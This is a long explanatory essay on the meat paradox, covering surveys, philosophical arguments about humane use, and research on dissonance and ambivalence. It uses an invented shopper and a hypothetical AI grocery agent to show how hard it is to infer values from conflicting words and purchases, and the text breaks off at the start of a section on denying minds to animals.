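# The meat paradox and which human attitude toward animals counts as the real value

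## Caring about animals and eating them: the problem and its terms

The meat paradox is that the same people care about animals and eat them. The psychologists Steve Loughnan, Brock Bastian and Nick Haslam, who did much of the early work on it, begin their 2014 review, *The Psychology of Eating Animals*, by observing that most people do both. Psychologists mainly want to know how people manage this, and so ask what they think, feel or avoid thinking about when they eat. The paradox also makes it difficult to learn what people value by watching them and asking them, because their behavior and their answers suggest different values.

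Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012), in *Don't Mind Meat?*, credit the term "meat paradox" to *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status* (2010), in which Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian had participants eat dried beef or dried nuts and then judge a cow. The paradox they had in mind was that people enjoy meat but disapprove of harming animals.

Some later researchers include discomfort in the definition. Gradidge, Zawisza and colleagues (2021), in *A Structured Literature Review of the Meat Paradox*, treat the paradox as a form of cognitive dissonance, which is discomfort from a clash between something one has committed to doing and one's attitudes or beliefs. Meat eaters may feel such discomfort, but that is a hypothesis, and three of the 73 articles they reviewed suggest that meat eaters don't. Someone who holds the humane-use view, on which killing animals for food is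 acceptable if they had a decent life first, might also see nothing to be uncomfortable about. It is safer to use "meat paradox" only for the co-occurrence of caring about animals and eating them, which leaves open whether the two conflict and why they occur together.

### How many people eat meat, and how many say they care

In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), a telephone poll of about 1,200 American adults in July 2026, 5% called themselves vegetarian. The share was 6% in 1999 and has been between 4% and 6% in every reading since. "Vegetarian" is a loose label, so it helps to have a poll about what people eat. *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?* (Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman, 2026) reports a January 2026 Harris Poll in which 2,096 American adults picked the description that best fitted how they eat. Again, 5% chose a description that ruled out meat, fish, seafood and poultry.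 Both polls rely on self-reports, but they agree closely.

The pattern is similar in Europe. In *Farm Animal Welfare on the Mind and Meat in the Diet*, Hajer, Borghuis and colleagues (2026) put the share of vegetarians and vegans in the European Union at about 4.6% in 2019 and 4% in 2023. In the Netherlands, where they did their own survey, more than nine in ten people eat meat.

Nearly as many people say they are concerned about animals as eat meat. Safe Food Advocacy Europe's *Europeans think the welfare of animals in farming should be better protected* (2023) reports that in 2023, 84% of respondents to the Eurobarometer, the EU's official opinion survey, said their country should protect farmed animals better. In a March 2023 survey of 1,000 US adults commissioned by the ASPCA, an animal-protection charity, 79% said they were somewhat or very concerned about the harm industrial farming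 does to animals' welfare.

A campaigning group paid for that American survey, and the question named "negative impacts" and an industrial system, which probably made concern easier to express. Riffkin's 2015 survey of 1,024 Americans, cited by Gradidge and colleagues, found that 54% were very or somewhat concerned about the welfare of animals in food production. The two surveys are eight years apart, so opinion may also have changed, but the 25-point difference is a reason not to treat "the share of people who care" as a single known quantity.

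These percentages come from separate polls, and none of the pollsters counted the people who both care about animals and eat them, but we can calculate a minimum. If 84% of Europeans want better protection for farmed animals and only 4% are vegetarian or vegan, then at least 80% want better protection and eat meat or fish. The same subtraction for the United States gives at least 74% with the ASPCA's figure and 49% with Riffkin's, so the meat paradox describes about half of adults even at the lowest estimate.

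Hajer and colleagues list the questions they used to measure concern about animals, which makes it unusually clear what their respondents agreed to. They surveyed 2,116 Dutch adults in December 2024 and built a concern score from five items: how important it is to protect the welfare of farm animals, whether farm animals should have better protection than they do, how important it is to improve welfare in slaughterhouses, whether welfare is currently insufficient, and whether eating meat contributes to animal suffering. None of the items was about whether killing an animal for food is wrong, so a respondent could get the highest possible score and think that it isn't. A high score therefore shows that someone wants animals to suffer less, but not what that person thinks anyone should eat.

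Hajer and colleagues note that in earlier national surveys, people who were more concerned about animals tended to eat somewhat less meat, though the link was not always strong and may partly come from respondents giving answers that make them look good. In their own survey, voters for left-wing parties were more concerned and ate meat less often. The pattern disappears across whole societies. Public concern has grown in recent decades, and in many countries the average person also eats more meat than before.

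### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish between stated and revealed preferences. A stated preference is what a person says they want or value. A revealed preference is what an observer infers the person wants from their choices, such as what they buy or how they vote. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a paper on whether language models act as they say they would, borrows this distinction and explains that the two diverge in people because statements lean toward ideals, intentions and whatever sounds respectable, while choices involve constraints and trade-offs. Hajer and colleagues, for example, cite research in which consumers stressed the importance of high welfare standards but acknowledged that they did not think about them when buying meat.

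An observer who infers a person's values from a purchase has to assume a good deal about the buyer, including what the buyer knows. This weakens purchases as evidence, even though they can seem more reliable than statements because a person can tell an interviewer that hens matter to them without giving anything up. Hatcheries in the egg industry commonly kill male chicks shortly after they hatch. In March 2026 the ASPCA commissioned a survey of 1,000 Americans who buy animal products, and 78% reported no prior knowledge of what happens to these chicks; about two-thirds did not know whether the eggs they usually buy involve the practice. When one of these people buys eggs, the purchase is almost no evidence of how much male chicks matter to them, and it may reflect price or convenience instead.

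A vote is a choice, so it also counts as revealed preference, but a voter chooses a rule for everyone, while a shopper chooses one carton. The same person's votes and purchases may not agree.

### What a value learner is

A value learner is an AI system that estimates what people value from their behavior, statements or judgments, and acts on the estimate. Developers build value learners because nobody knows how to write down everything people care about in a form a machine could follow. In one old family of methods, inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what someone does and infers the goals that would explain it. Chatbot makers more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model toward the ones people prefer.

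*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes the thinking behind this second method, using a label from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who in 2024 called it "preferentist". It has three assumptions:

- Preferences represent human values adequately.
- To be rational is to satisfy one's preferences as fully as possible.
- Fitting an AI model to data about preferences is a sound way to make it safe.

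The meat paradox challenges the first assumption before the other two become relevant. If what someone says conflicts with what they buy, "their preferences" does not yet refer to anything definite for the system to fit.

In the experiment behind *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI model more effectively by making choices than by writing instructions, apparently because they had trouble putting what they wanted into words. Many did not realize this and delegated to the less accurate version of the agent. This favors choices as a means of communication, but the finding does not automatically extend to the harder case of people whose words and choices disagree. The paper leaves such cases to future work because a person's true preferences may then be unclear.

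### Maria

Maria, an invented example, eats meat at nine dinners in ten, though she wishes she ate less. She says that the suffering of farmed animals matters, and as far as she can tell, she means it. She buys the cheapest eggs, which come from caged hens, but she voted in a state ballot to ban the sale of such eggs.

Maria's record does not divide neatly into words and deeds. The dinners, the eggs and the vote are all deeds, but the vote goes against the eggs. Her wish to eat less meat is a second-order desire, a desire about her own desires, and it is the only item on the list in which she judges the rest.

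Someone who knew all this about her could read it in at least four ways:

- Her concern is real, and her conduct falls short of it.
- Her conduct shows what she values, and her words are cheap.
- Her concern and her conduct are both real and are consistent with each other, as they would be if she wants a law that binds every farm but sees no point in paying extra alone.
- Her words, purchases and vote are all partial evidence of something that none of them states, such as what she would conclude if she knew more and thought it through.

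A psychologist can treat these as rival hypotheses and take time to choose among them, but an AI agent that does Maria's shopping has to buy something this week. Suppose she gives it access to her grocery account and tells it to buy what she would want. What it should do depends on how it interprets the same record of her words and conduct. If her conduct falls short of a real concern, the agent should probably buy the cage-free eggs and plan fewer dinners with meat. If her words express little real concern, it should buy what she has always bought. If her concern and her conduct are consistent, it should also buy the usual eggs, but an agent that helped her fill in a ballot should mark it in favor of the ban. And if everything in her record is partial evidence, the agent has reason to ask her some questions before it settles into a pattern.

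Developers already test agents in roughly this position. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) presents TAC, a benchmark that measures what AI models do about animal welfare when they have the authority to make purchases. Most earlier tests scored what models write in answer to questions. The paper raises the possibility that agents trained on human data will inherit the human gap, writing sympathetically about animals and then booking the bullfight. It also points to evidence that a model's good answers in conversation don't reliably predict how it will act as an agent. To correct this, a developer would first have to decide what correct behavior is, which for a customer like Maria means choosing a reading.

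Mistakes in either direction do harm. An agent that wrongly takes Maria's purchases as her values will keep filling her freezer with food she wishes she ate less of, and more efficiently than she did. If it wrongly treats her professed concern as the whole of her values, it will spend her money on eggs she would not have chosen and interfere with her dinner for a principle she may hold only loosely. The hens are affected too, but the agent gives their welfare exactly as much weight as it estimates Maria does.

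The agent's errors can also reinforce themselves. Each carton it buys goes into Maria's purchase history, and if the agent later updates its estimate from that history, it will count cheap eggs that Maria never chose. After a year, most of the evidence about which eggs Maria wants would come from the agent's own earlier guesses.

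## Whether caring about animals and eating them are inconsistent

On one reading of Maria's record, her concern for farmed animals and her grocery shopping are consistent. They could be. "I care about animals" and "I eat animals" do not contradict each other as they stand, and it takes several more premises to get a contradiction out of them:

1. Animals' suffering matters morally, which is a reason not to cause it.
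2. Buying this food causes animals to suffer.
3. What the eater gets out of the food does not outweigh that suffering.
4. The eater believes all three.

Someone who believes the first three is committed to thinking that she should not buy the food. If she also thinks that buying it is fine, her beliefs contradict each other. If she agrees that she shouldn't buy it but does so anyway, her beliefs are consistent, but her conduct conflicts with her judgment. The premises are about a particular food, and the answer can differ between a caged hen's eggs and a lamb that lived on a hillside, so the same person can be inconsistent about one and consistent about the other.

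*Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* (Sayat and Bozo, 2025) presents a Turkish adaptation of Rothgerber's 2013 scale of common defenses of eating meat. The first five defenses below paraphrase items from the scale.

| Defense | Premise it rejects |
|---|---|
| Animals don't really suffer on farms or at slaughter | 2 |
| People may eat certain animals because farmers breed them for it | 1, at least for those animals |
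| A healthy diet needs meat | 3 |
| Meat tastes too good to worry about the critics | 3, if the speaker means that the pleasure is worth it |
| I don't like to think about where my meat comes from | None |
| The animals I eat lived well and died quickly | 2 |
| One shopper can't change what farms do | 2 |

The defenses that reject premise 2, like the one about health, are factual claims that can be wrong. Someone who wrongly believes that her chicken had a pleasant life is misinformed but not inconsistent. The shopper who avoids thinking about farms has no answer to the argument, but while she manages to avoid the thought, it is doubtful that she actively believes premise 2.

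### The humane-use view

People who hold the humane-use view accept premise 1 but see little wrong in killing an animal that has lived well. Temple Grandin openly holds this view. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Meat Paradox*, she designs slaughterhouses, eats meat, has defended eating it in print, and has spent much of her career making farms and slaughter plants more humane. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare also held this view, and called himself a "demi-vegetarian" because he ate little meat and was choosy about its source.

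In *Eating animals the nice way*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan (2008) carefully states the case for the view, though he rejects it. He calls the practice "benign carnivorism" and imagines it under ideal conditions. The animals live at least as well as their counterparts in the wild, and for a considerable part of their natural lifespan. They die painlessly, and new animals with equally good lives replace them. None of these animals would have existed without the practice.

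McMahan gives two possible reasons why an animal's death would matter much less than its suffering. A cow can suffer physically about as much as a person can, but it can't have the best things in a human life, such as achievement, knowledge and deep relationships, so it loses less by dying. It also has little sense of itself over time and no plans for death to frustrate. If both points are right, a person can care a great deal about cows' welfare while caring rather little about the length of their lives.

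The idea that people have protections against being used that animals lack also supports this view. Most people think it wrong to kill one person for organs that would save five. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick considered whether such constraints might apply only to humans, with animals' interests simply counted in a sum of benefits and harms. He called this "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". Nozick did not endorse the position, as Kahane and Caviola note in *Are the Folk Utilitarian About Animals?*, but others have come close. They quote Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that killing a chicken for dinner infringes no claim of the chicken's and that one may kill one chicken to save five.

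Under Nozick's phrase "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people," meat eaters must still count a hen's suffering in full when weighing the harms and benefits of eating her. The phrase removes only the objection that would remain even if the benefits were greater. So someone who accepts it and buys factory-farmed chicken still has to reject premise 2 or premise 3. Kantians can also extend moral protection to animals. In *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues from Kant's moral philosophy that people have no right to perform painful or fatal experiments on animals.

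### McMahan's objections

McMahan does not think that animals have the rights people have. He imagines a society that creates extra people on the condition that doctors will painlessly kill them at fifty for their organs. He thinks this would be wrong even if their lives were good and they would not otherwise have existed. But he thinks it could be permissible to kill a chimpanzee if its organs would save two children. He therefore argues against benign carnivorism on the basis of interests alone, as its defenders prefer.

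He first argues against the claim that suffering matters much more than life. If it did, it would be better to kill an animal painlessly before it could suffer. People don't treat their pets this way. Owners put dogs through painful operations because the good months afterward are worth it, which means that the dog's future has some value to weigh against its pain.

McMahan then asks what each side stands to gain or lose when the farmer is about to kill the animal. Suppose it will provide one meal each for twenty people. Their only interest is in the difference between eating meat and eating a decent plant-based meal, and that difference lasts a few minutes per person. The animal loses several years of life, including several years of meals. McMahan answers the complaint that philosophers underrate the pleasure of eating by saying that animals seem to enjoy it too. Even after heavily discounting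 the animal's interest in living because of its weak connection to its own future, he finds it hard to believe that the diners' interests outweigh the animal's.

McMahan denies the defense that killing animals for food is justified because they would not otherwise have existed. He grants that existence can be good for an animal whose life is good. But an animal has no interest in coming into existence before it exists, and having created it doesn't entitle the farmer to kill it, just as having created their children doesn't entitle parents to kill them.

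McMahan himself identifies the weak point in this argument. Most people think there is a strong reason not to create someone who would be miserable, but no strong reason to create someone just because they would be happy. He knows of no satisfactory explanation for the difference. If the happiness of a life is a reason to create it, the defender can insist on judging the practice as a whole, and then the alternative to a cow with a good short life is no cow. McMahan also considers animals engineered to drop dead at the age when a farmer would have killed them. He feels that this would be just as wrong even though it involves no killing, but finds the feeling hard to justify.

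In *The Ethics of Benign Carnivorism*, Danaher (2014) reads McMahan as ruling out all but an outlandish version of benign carnivorism. Danaher eats meat and takes this as a challenge to his own habits. McMahan's objections are strong, but they depend on how much an animal's future is worth and whether the prospect of a good life is a reason to create an animal, and a person can consistently disagree with McMahan about both.

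### Whether ordinary people hold the view

In May 2015, Gallup asked 497 Americans to choose among three statements about animals. *In U.S., More Say Animals Should Have Same Rights as People* (Riffkin, 2015) reports that 62% chose the statement that animals deserve some protection but people may still use them for human benefit. Another 32%, up from 25% in 2008, said animals deserve the same rights as people to be free from harm and exploitation, and 3% said animals need little protection. The most common answer is close to the humane-use view, although it mentions neither food nor killing. When Gallup first polled on the question in 2003, it also found majorities against banning hunting or animal research and a clear majority for strict laws on the treatment of farm animals.

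The 32% are harder to interpret. About 5% of Americans are vegetarian, so at least 27% eat animals and also said that animals have the same right as people to be free from exploitation. The Week's *One-third of Americans think animals should have the same rights as people* suggested that either many people aren't sure what they believe or they think human rights don't include protection from being eaten.

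The first explanation is more likely. *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017* (Anthis, 2017) polled 1,094 American adults. Of those with an opinion, 47.4% supported a ban on slaughterhouses, yet 97.5% agreed that eating animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them what to do about it. So roughly 45% must have agreed with both, and it is hard to see how both could be true. The first result was not a fluke, since *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey* (Ladak and Anthis, 2022) found almost the same support for a ban, 49.1%, four years later.

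Support shrinks once people have to think about the proposal. In the 2022 surveys behind Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, respondents read an explanation of what a slaughterhouse is and some arguments for and against a ban. Only 15.7% then supported a ban, and 67.7% opposed it. These answers are better evidence of what people think about killing than agreement with a one-line statement, which can express little more than unease about slaughter. Similarly, Animal Welfare Institute's *Consumer Perceptions of Farm Animal Welfare* cites an industry-group survey in which most respondents had no problem eating animals that farmers had treated humanely. In *Animal Polling*, an online American survey, 617 people answered a question about what should happen with farming practices that many consider inhumane. Only 5% chose the answer that consumers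 should not eat meat, while 22% chose the answer that consumers should buy only from more humane companies.

### Experiments on harming a few to save many

In *Utilitarianism for Animals, Kantianism for People?*, Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020) report ten studies with 4,662 participants. They asked people to judge particular cases, rather than choose among ready-made positions as in polls, and checked which moral view best fitted the judgments.

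In the first study, 905 Americans read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals. The only way to find a vaccine was to infect 10 healthy individuals, who would die. Each participant read about a single species, either humans or one of five animal species. Participants rated the sacrifice from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right), with 4 as neutral. They could also say that killing the 10 would never be right, however many it saved.

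| Species | Average rating | "Never right" |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% |

Utilitarians about animals should have given ratings close to 7 for the animals, since the sacrifice saves ten times as many as it kills. Participants' ratings were lower, and a quarter of participants would never sacrifice the pigs. Caviola and colleagues conclude that people apply constraints against harm to every species but weaken them for species they value less. Kahane and Caviola summarize the finding as people seeing such harm to animals as "somewhat wrong", which is a little strong because every average rating for animals is on the permissible side of neutral.

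A further study with 124 participants used a technique that separates reluctance to harm the few from the wish to save the many. The reluctance was more than one standard deviation weaker for animals than for humans, while the wish to save the many did not differ significantly. The pattern also held when money was at stake. Kahane and Caviola report that 208 Oxford students heard about planned medical research, which they didn't know was fictional, that would hurt 50 infants, or 50 young pigs, to help thousands of the same species. Out of a £3 payment, they gave an average of 52p to a campaign against the research on infants and 21p to one against the research on pigs.

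These experiments support half of the humane-use view, that people place weaker constraints on using animals than on using people. But the benefit in the dilemmas was always saving other lives or providing a medical treatment, never food. A person who hesitates to kill 10 pigs to save 100 has not thereby agreed that a pig may be killed for the pleasure of eating it, and if anything seems to need a better reason. The experiments also don't show that the weaker constraints are justified. Caviola and colleagues found that these constraints came partly from participants seeing animals as less able to suffer, and partly from species membership alone.

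### Whether people buy what the view permits

The humane-use view rules out a lot of food. In *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices*, Polanco and Troy (2025) report that 99% of American farmed animals live on factory farms. They also asked 1,049 Americans about standard practices on these farms, such as battery cages and routine mutilations. Depending on the practice, 71% to 85% called it unacceptable, according to Sentient Media's *More Than 71% of Americans Oppose Common Factory Farming Practices*.

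The 99% figure is a share of animals, most of which are small. A cow yields about 200 times as much meat as a chicken, so the factory-farmed share of meat by weight may be lower. Even so, most American meat eaters cannot be buying mainly what the humane-use view permits. Britain is closer to meeting that standard for at least one product. Free-range eggs have risen from 10% to 75% of production there, according to Our World in Data's *Three-quarters of eggs produced in the United Kingdom are free-range*.

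Anthis found that 75.4% of surveyed Americans with an opinion said the animal products they buy usually come from humanely treated animals. Fewer (58%) said most farmed animals are treated well, so some respondents apparently believed their own shopping was better than average. In a 2023 ASPCA survey, 64% to 82% of respondents, depending on the product, said they looked for higher-welfare or plant-based options, but only 11% to 21% knew that most of what stores sell comes from factory farms.

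Premise 4 fails for these shoppers because they do not believe that their food causes serious suffering. They can sincerely hold the humane-use view and still buy food that violates it, since they are mistaken about the facts. The mistake is less innocent if they avoided finding out.

Ignorance does not explain every case. In the industry-group survey that the Animal Welfare Institute cites, only 25% believed that American meat comes from humanely treated animals. In Innovate Animal Ag's *American Views on Technology in Animal Agriculture*, 65% wanted food companies to guarantee humane treatment, but only 30% had ever hesitated to buy meat or eggs because of welfare. Someone who suspects that the chicken she buys lived badly, thinks this matters, and has never hesitated to buy it cannot appeal to the humane-use view. Either she thinks that eating the chicken matters more than how it lived,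 or she is not acting on her own judgment.

### Contradiction, failure to act, and low weight

Suppose that cage-free eggs cost $2 more per carton and that Maria buys the caged ones. She might believe both that the hens' suffering outweighs the $2 and that her purchase is all right, which is a contradiction. She might instead believe that she ought to pay the $2 but not do so. That is a gap between her values and her action, and it is also weakness of will if she acts freely. Or she might think that sparing the hens a cage is worth only 50 cents to her. In that case she rejects premise 3, and her purchase follows from her values.

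All three Marias leave the store with the same carton, but they would behave differently in other circumstances. If the price difference fell to 40 cents, the Maria whose concern is worth 50 cents to her would switch, but someone with no concern would not. The Maria who fails to act on her judgment might welcome a standing order, so that she no longer had to choose at the store. The Maria with contradictory beliefs would have to give up one of them if a friend pointed out the contradiction, though it is hard to predict which.

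There is decent evidence that many people's concern for animals is real but small. PigUA.info's *Two-thirds of UK consumers consider animal welfare when choosing food* (2026) reports a University of Reading study of 3,013 people in Britain, 66% of whom said animal welfare influences what they buy. Households were willing to pay about £1.61 a week (£84 a year) to phase out farrowing crates, which confine sows around the time they give birth. A June 2026 poll in the Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation's *CAWF National Polling Report 2026* (2026) found that concern for farm animals was widespread in Britain but was not most voters' top political priority.

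These answers are consistent with the high levels of concern in other polls, because whether something is important to people and how much they would give up for it are different questions. Open Philanthropy cites a survey in which more than 75% of respondents across 14 countries agreed that farm animals' welfare was important to them. A person can truthfully agree with that and still be unwilling to pay more than 50 cents a carton for better welfare.

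How much concern people show also depends on how researchers measure it. Anthis asked Americans how much of an imaginary $10 they would give to an organization that helps farmed animals, and their average answer was $5.97, or about 60%. The Oxford students gave up 7% of their payment for the pigs. The two studies involved different people and causes, and only the Oxford students gave up real money.

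Caring about animals and eating them are consistent if people give animals little weight. But in the survey by Anthis, 87.3% said that farmed animals feel pain roughly as humans do. Anyone who believes this and still ranks a hen's years in a cage below a small saving has to hold that the same pain counts for much less when a hen feels it. Some people may well hold that, but the experiments on sacrifice are not evidence that they do. Kahane and Caviola say that weaker constraints on harming animals don't show that people think an identical pain matters less in an animal. A low willingness to pay can also come from a tight budget or doubt that the money would reach the hens.

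## Whether meat eaters feel a conflict

Discomfort about eating meat is a possible clue to what a meat eater values, because someone who eats it against her own judgment might well feel bad, while someone whose values permit it has no reason to. Psychologists have looked for this discomfort using questionnaires, food diaries and recordings of computer mouse movements.

### Ambivalence and dissonance

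Buttlar and Pauer (2026), in *Disentangling the meat paradox*, distinguish two kinds of conflict. Ambivalence is a conflict within an attitude, as when someone thinks both that meat tastes good and that producing it harms animals. Dissonance is a conflict between an attitude and a commitment, such as having ordered a steak. Psychologists call ambivalence "potential" when a person merely holds both evaluations and "felt" when she notices that they conflict, which is what makes ambivalence unpleasant.

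Buttlar, Pauer and van Harreveld (2025), in *The model of ambivalent choice and dissonant commitment*, place ambivalence before a choice and dissonance after it. Their example is a diner with a menu, whom we can call Maria. She considers the steak and thinks both that it is delicious and that somebody slaughtered an animal to make it. She would feel no conflict if only one of these thoughts came to mind, but with both she feels torn and worries that she will regret her choice. She can reread the menu to put off deciding, tell herself that the farm is to blame, look for information, or talk herself into a more one-sided view of meat. Once she orders the steak, whatever she still holds against meat conflicts with what she has done, and she may feel guilt, regret or shame.

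The timing matters because people are more open to either option before they choose. Once Maria has ordered, she can change her mind about the cow more easily than she can change her order. Dissonance therefore tends to make people defend what they did, for instance by rating animals as less able to think or feel. People sometimes reconsider instead, and Buttlar and Pauer argue that this is more likely when the conflict is strong or recurs. A lifelong habit is also a commitment, so a meat eater can feel dissonance even when she isn't eating, if something reminds her of what she usually eats.

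The boundary between ambivalence and dissonance is partly a convention. Leon Festinger, who introduced the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957, originally defined dissonance broadly enough to cover both. But the distinction is useful for reading the surveys, which mostly ask people whether they have mixed feelings about meat and so measure ambivalence.

### How common the conflict is

Buttlar, Pauer and colleagues (2023) report the highest figures in *The Meat Ambivalence Questionnaire*. They recruited 235 people, mostly women, through a German university and asked what they thought when they thought about meat, whether they had conflicted thoughts about it, and when. Of the 122 omnivores, 94.3% gave at least one evaluation that went against their main attitude, as did 70.8% of the 113 vegetarians and vegans.

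These percentages count people with mixed opinions, whether or not those opinions make them uncomfortable. An omnivore who loves meat and mentions that beef is bad for the climate is included in the 94.3%, even if the thought has never troubled him. The criterion is so easy to meet that most vegetarians and vegans meet it too, since they can still name something good about meat.

Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2022), in *Meating Conflict*, asked 555 German meat eaters how far they had conflicting thoughts or feelings about eating meat. A market research company had selected the participants to resemble the adult population. After keeping a food diary for six days, they answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much"). Anyone who answered 2 or higher counted as conflicted, and 66.8% did. The average was 2.39, below the midpoint of the scale. Excluding the third who answered 1,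 the average works out at about 3.1, so those who felt conflicted typically felt moderately so. Most participants had read a paragraph meant to reduce their meat eating before they answered, though Pauer and colleagues found no sign that it affected the results.

They calculated potential ambivalence separately, from ratings of how positive (P) and how negative (N) each person's thoughts about meat were, both on a scale from 1 to 5:

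(P + N)/2 − |P − N|

Someone who answers 5 to both questions scores 5, the maximum, and someone who answers 5 and 1 scores −1. This score predicted felt conflict only moderately, so people can hold both views of meat without being much bothered. Women and people with more vegetarians among their friends and family reported feeling more conflict, mainly when their potential ambivalence was low or average.

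People who felt more conflicted ate meat at slightly fewer meals (a correlation of −0.18). The link disappeared when Pauer and colleagues adjusted for how positively and negatively people thought of meat. They note that this adjustment removes part of the effect they were studying, because feeling conflicted can make people think worse of meat. The diary data alone don't show whether feeling conflicted makes people eat less meat, or whether people who dislike meat more both feel more conflicted and eat less of it.

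### Mouse movements and daily life

Buttlar and Walther (2018), in *Measuring the Meat Paradox*, wanted a measure that did not depend on what people say about themselves. They had 32 omnivores and 32 people who did not eat meat judge pictures of food by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to a "positive" or "negative" button at the top. Someone with no doubts moves almost straight to the chosen button, while someone drawn to the other answer first swerves toward the other button.

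The omnivores swerved more than twice as far as the others for pictures of salmon, chicken and steak (0.10 against 0.04 on the software's scale), but the two groups did not reliably differ for peas, potatoes and rice. The omnivores also took about a tenth of a second longer over the meat, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

The method can detect a hesitation that people would not report, but it does not identify the reason. Some of the pictures showed raw meat, and a person can hesitate to call a raw chicken breast "positive" without thinking about the animal it came from.

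In *The temporal dynamics of attitudinal conflict in daily life*, Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024) studied conflicts about meat through experience sampling, asking participants repeatedly over ordinary days what they were doing and feeling. Buttlar and Pauer report that omnivores felt more torn when their thoughts about meat were more mixed, especially when they felt they had to decide what to eat. Omnivores also regularly felt dissonance after meals that went against their attitudes, whereas earlier psychologists had argued that meat eaters rarely feel it in daily life because they are so good at preventing it.

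At first, people who felt dissonance denied responsibility for having chosen meat. When the conflict came back, they tended not to repeat the denial, and their evaluations of meat became more consistent instead. Buttlar and Pauer think this second response takes more effort because it deals with the source of the conflict, but the resulting attitude need not favor animals. Buttlar and colleagues cite the same study as an example of people changing their attitudes to match their behavior, which for someone who has just eaten meat means viewing meat more favorably. They also cite it as evidence that such changes may not last. A value learner that asked Maria about meat an hour after her steak might therefore record an attitude that eating the steak had produced.

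### What sets it off

Thinking of a vegetarian may be enough to make meat eaters feel a conflict. Rothgerber (2014), in *Efforts to overcome vegetarian-induced dissonance among meat eaters*, ran five online experiments, each with 68 to 90 Americans. In the first, participants read about a student who was either vegetarian or on a gluten-free diet. Those who read about the vegetarian then rated animals' emotions as less similar to human ones than the others did. Rothgerber interprets this as a defense against dissonance, but acknowledges that the first four experiments support the theory only indirectly, because they measured the supposed defenses and not the discomfort.

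The fifth experiment did measure discomfort, in 78 participants. Some first estimated how moral most vegetarians would think they were, given what they normally ate. They then rated their anxiety, nervousness, tension and discomfort at an average of 2.41 on a 7-point scale, compared with 1.81 in the control group. Both averages are close to the bottom of the scale. Some of the difference may also come from ordinary unease at being thought immoral, which people can feel even if they disagree with the judgment.

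Other researchers have mostly used more direct reminders. Gradidge and colleagues found 32 articles that examined triggers of the conflict. Eight tested reminders that meat comes from animals, four tested reminders of animals' suffering, and only one tested exposure to vegetarians.

### What the measurements leave open

Psychologists usually infer dissonance without measuring it. They remind people that meat comes from animals, find that they then defend meat more strongly, and conclude that discomfort caused the change. Only five of the 73 articles that Gradidge and colleagues reviewed measured the discomfort directly. All five supported the theory, but that is limited evidence for such a widely accepted explanation.

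The three articles that suggest meat eaters feel no dissonance give different reasons:

- People can hold contradictory views without minding. Some participants called meat sustainable in an interview and unsustainable in a focus group.
- Environmental researchers who ate meat had coherent explanations, for example that only changes to the whole system would help.
- Some people did not know about meat's effects on health and the environment.

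Gradidge and colleagues answer that all of this could be dissonance reduction, since the explanations may be excuses and the ignorance may be deliberate. They may be right, but if calm, reasons and ignorance all count as signs of well-managed discomfort, it is hard to see how a meat eater who never felt discomfort would differ. More direct measurements would help distinguish meat eaters who manage their discomfort from those who never had any.

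Discomfort about meat can also have little to do with animals. The answers that Buttlar and colleagues collected fell into five areas: animals, sustainability, health, the social side of eating, and the senses. The question behind the 66.8% did not distinguish between them, so someone who worries only about cholesterol counts as conflicted. Some evidence suggests that animals matter most, however. Buttlar and Pauer report that omnivores mentioned animal ethics most often when explaining why they felt torn. They also describe an experiment in which texts about animal welfare or the environment produced dissonance about eating meat, but a text about personal health did not.

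Researchers may create some of the conflict by asking about it. In another study, Pauer and colleagues asked 189 people, most of them from North America, to write two arguments for and two against either eating meat or vaccination. Those who had written about meat rated their conflict about eating it at 4.70 out of 10, and the others rated theirs at 3.87. Pauer and colleagues think the exercise brought out a conflict that was already there, because potential ambivalence was no higher in the group that wrote about meat. They may be right, but some people who can list two drawbacks of meat when asked may rarely think of them otherwise.

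The same exercise made people more inclined to say they would eat less meat the following week, but it did not noticeably increase how much they offered to a charity for farmed animals. The two groups offered an average of $1.93 and $1.79 from a possible $10 bonus, a difference that could easily be chance.

### What a lack of discomfort would show

Suppose Maria eats a pork chop and feels fine. We can infer little about her values from this, because she would feel a conflict only if both sides of it came to mind, and habit, custom and a preference for not knowing can all keep her from thinking about the pig. She might also believe the pig lived well, have already talked herself out of the conflict, or not be much bothered by inconsistency. Buttlar and colleagues note that most research on such conflicts comes from Western countries, and that people from Eastern cultures may tolerate contradictions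 more easily.

If she felt calm while choosing the chop, with an accurate picture of the pig's life in mind and without looking for an excuse, it would be more likely that she gives pigs little weight or sees nothing wrong in what happened to this one. Even then, her calm would not be conclusive, since people can get used to doing what they think they shouldn't.

If a meat eater feels torn, something about meat probably bothers her, but the feeling doesn't show how much it matters to her. Buttlar and Pauer argue that negative evaluations weigh more heavily than positive ones in producing conflict, so even a minor objection can make someone who mostly likes meat feel intensely torn. The feeling also doesn't show which side she would give up if she thought it through. Vegetarians can feel torn about meat too, and few people would conclude that what they really value is eating it.

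## Denying minds to animals that are eaten

A meat eater who feels torn can give up meat, or she can lower her opinion of the animal's mind. Psychologists call the second response mind denial, or dementalizing. It means rating an animal as less able to think or feel because one eats it. Many people believe that prawns have little mental life, and they may be right. Their belief is mind denial only if eating prawns, or wanting to, helped to produce it.

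### The proposed mechanism

Bastian and Loughnan (2017), in *Resolving the meat-paradox*, give the fullest account of how this might work. It goes roughly as follows:

1. People object to harming something only if they think it can suffer. Smashing a rock damages the rock, but nobody minds on the rock's behalf.
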